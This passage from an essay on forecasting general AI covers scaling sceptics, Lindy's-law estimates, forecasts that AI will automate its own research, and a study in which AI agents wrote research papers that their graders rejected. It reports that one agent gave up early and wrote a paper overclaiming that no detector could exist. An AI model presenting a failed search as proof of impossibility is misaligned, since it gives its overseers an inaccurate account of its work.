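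Of these researchers, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus would go back furthest in the development of AI methods. He expects general intelligence to combine deep learning with something else. He points out that scaling laws are empirical observations, like Moore's law, and not laws of nature. He is right, but empirical patterns can last a long time, and Moore's law held for about half a century.

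The firmest sceptics remained unconvinced by the models of September 2026. That month LeCun still rejected language models as a route to human-level intelligence, and Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was a general intelligence. In Transformer's own assessment, there is little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working, and the doubts rest on a hunch about such a crude method.

### How long a new idea might take

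If a new idea is needed, it may not take long to arrive. Astral Codex Ten estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted *a* years will probably last about another *a* years. The essay's figures fit the formula *t*/(*t* + *a*) for the chance of an advance of a given size within the next *t* years, where *a* is the number of years since the last advance of that size.

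| Size of the advance | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers and language models | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |

So someone who is sure that general intelligence needs another idea as important as the transformer should still allow a one-in-four chance that somebody finds it by 2029. The essay adds that a new method could spread quickly, because the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went mostly into scaling up, and the big computers now exist.

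The rule doesn't depend on how hard the problem is. The essay's list of landmarks has a gap from the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 until 2010. Anyone who applied the rule in 1976 would have given even odds of a new landmark by 1985. The delay doesn't refute the rule, which gave a 21 per cent chance of waiting until 2010 or later. But a forecast compatible with waits of both three years and 34 is only slightly more useful than McCarthy's five or 500. The rule is still a fair reply to people who assume that a missing idea must be decades away.

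### Whether AI can do the research itself

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that AI may soon improve itself without any radical new ideas. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) concludes that the work is mostly like building with Lego, rather than discovering general relativity. Researchers take a system that works, enlarge some part of it, see what breaks, repair it and enlarge it again. Occasionally someone comes up with a new idea like the transformer. Clark thinks AI can't yet do that, but he expects it to keep improving itself anyway, only more slowly. He sees a more than 60 per cent chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement.

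His evidence is a series of tests on the routine parts of the job:

| Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing published results from the original code | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 |
| Speeding up a training program for a small model | 2.9 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 |

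A person would need four to eight hours to make the training program four times as fast. The agents did less well at the later training of small models. The best of them scored 25 to 28 per cent, against 51 per cent for versions that human researchers trained.

In all these tasks, people had defined success in advance and a program could measure it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent on research without such a measure. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, graphics processors and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's two papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

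The agents handled the engineering very well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and the people in charge stepped in only to handle logistics, extend a deadline and ask for clearer writing. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors started with, but the agents tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked data and gave them up too soon. One task was to design a detector that warns when a model receives data unlike its training examples. The agent ruled out six approaches in fourteen hours. It had 110 hours left, but instead of trying a fundamentally different approach, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The paper's reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

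Both agents could also ask another AI program to review their drafts. The program never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They were stuck much like the researchers on the hill with nine designs.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the experiment's weaknesses. There were only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. But they could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and several models stronger than Opus 4.8 have since come out.

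Clark granted that AI can't produce ideas like the transformer, but the agents failed at more ordinary tasks, such as choosing an experiment that would settle the question and noticing when to start again. His cycle of enlarging and repairing needs less of that judgement, because a falling loss shows that a repair has worked. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research. If most of it comes from work that can be scored, AI could greatly speed up incremental advances while doing little to bring a breakthrough closer.

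If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most of the past gains came from the transformer, a system that automated all the other improvements would have missed the biggest one. But Vaswani and colleagues arrived at the transformer by removing a part from an existing design, and an automated search might try that too.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes how some pessimists think today's architectures may be unable to reach general intelligence or to invent an architecture that could. People would then have to find the missing idea. The two rejected papers are consistent with this view but are very weak evidence of a permanent limit. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) is also sceptical of rapid self-improvement. He judges that AI systems had made no clear progress on a set of real research tasks from OpenAI.

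### How far to trust the experts

People who agree about the technology can still disagree about general intelligence, because they define it differently. Brockman means a machine that can do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, says general intelligence has already arrived. He means an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he puts the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Huang might well say that general intelligence has not arrived if he used Brockman's definition.

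Many of the experts also have money at stake. Russell says that AI companies have invested too much to admit a mistake and can only "double down". Brockman, Altman and Clark all work for companies whose value depends on further progress. The sceptics have interests too. Several have left the leading AI companies to build alternatives, with billions of dollars in backing. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI study, works for IBM. The company's article *Beyond big models* quotes her argument for combining different approaches and also promotes IBM's own work on structured reasoning. These interests don't make anyone wrong, but when people sell what they predict, their reasons deserve more weight than the prediction itself.

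Researchers have predicted the speed of progress poorly, and recently they have tended to underestimate it. When Live Science covered the AAAI survey, some respondents thought progress had stalled because GPT-5 had not yet appeared. OpenAI released it in August 2025, and it scored well above GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's index. A sceptic could reply that reasoning training produced much of the improvement, so scaling alone had still not been enough. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts, concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Experts who underestimate the speed of progress can still be right that current methods will leave something missing.

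Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their collaborators for predictions before running their experiment. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, which didn't happen. The group's predictions about the research itself were more accurate, with a median estimate of a 30 per cent chance that a paper would earn even a weak acceptance.

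*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a poll from the early 2010s in which researchers could pick any number of approaches that might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Cognitive science came first, with 47.9 per cent. Fewer researchers chose the three main ingredients of today's systems, which are artificial neural networks (39.6 per cent), faster hardware (37.3) and large datasets (35.5). Answers also varied between groups. In a group from conferences on general intelligence, 46 per cent chose copying a whole brain in software, but nobody in a group of leading AI authors did.

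Nearly a third of respondents (32.5 per cent) chose methods that were "completely unknown" at the time. As with McCarthy, whether they were right depends on whether the transformer counts as a new idea.
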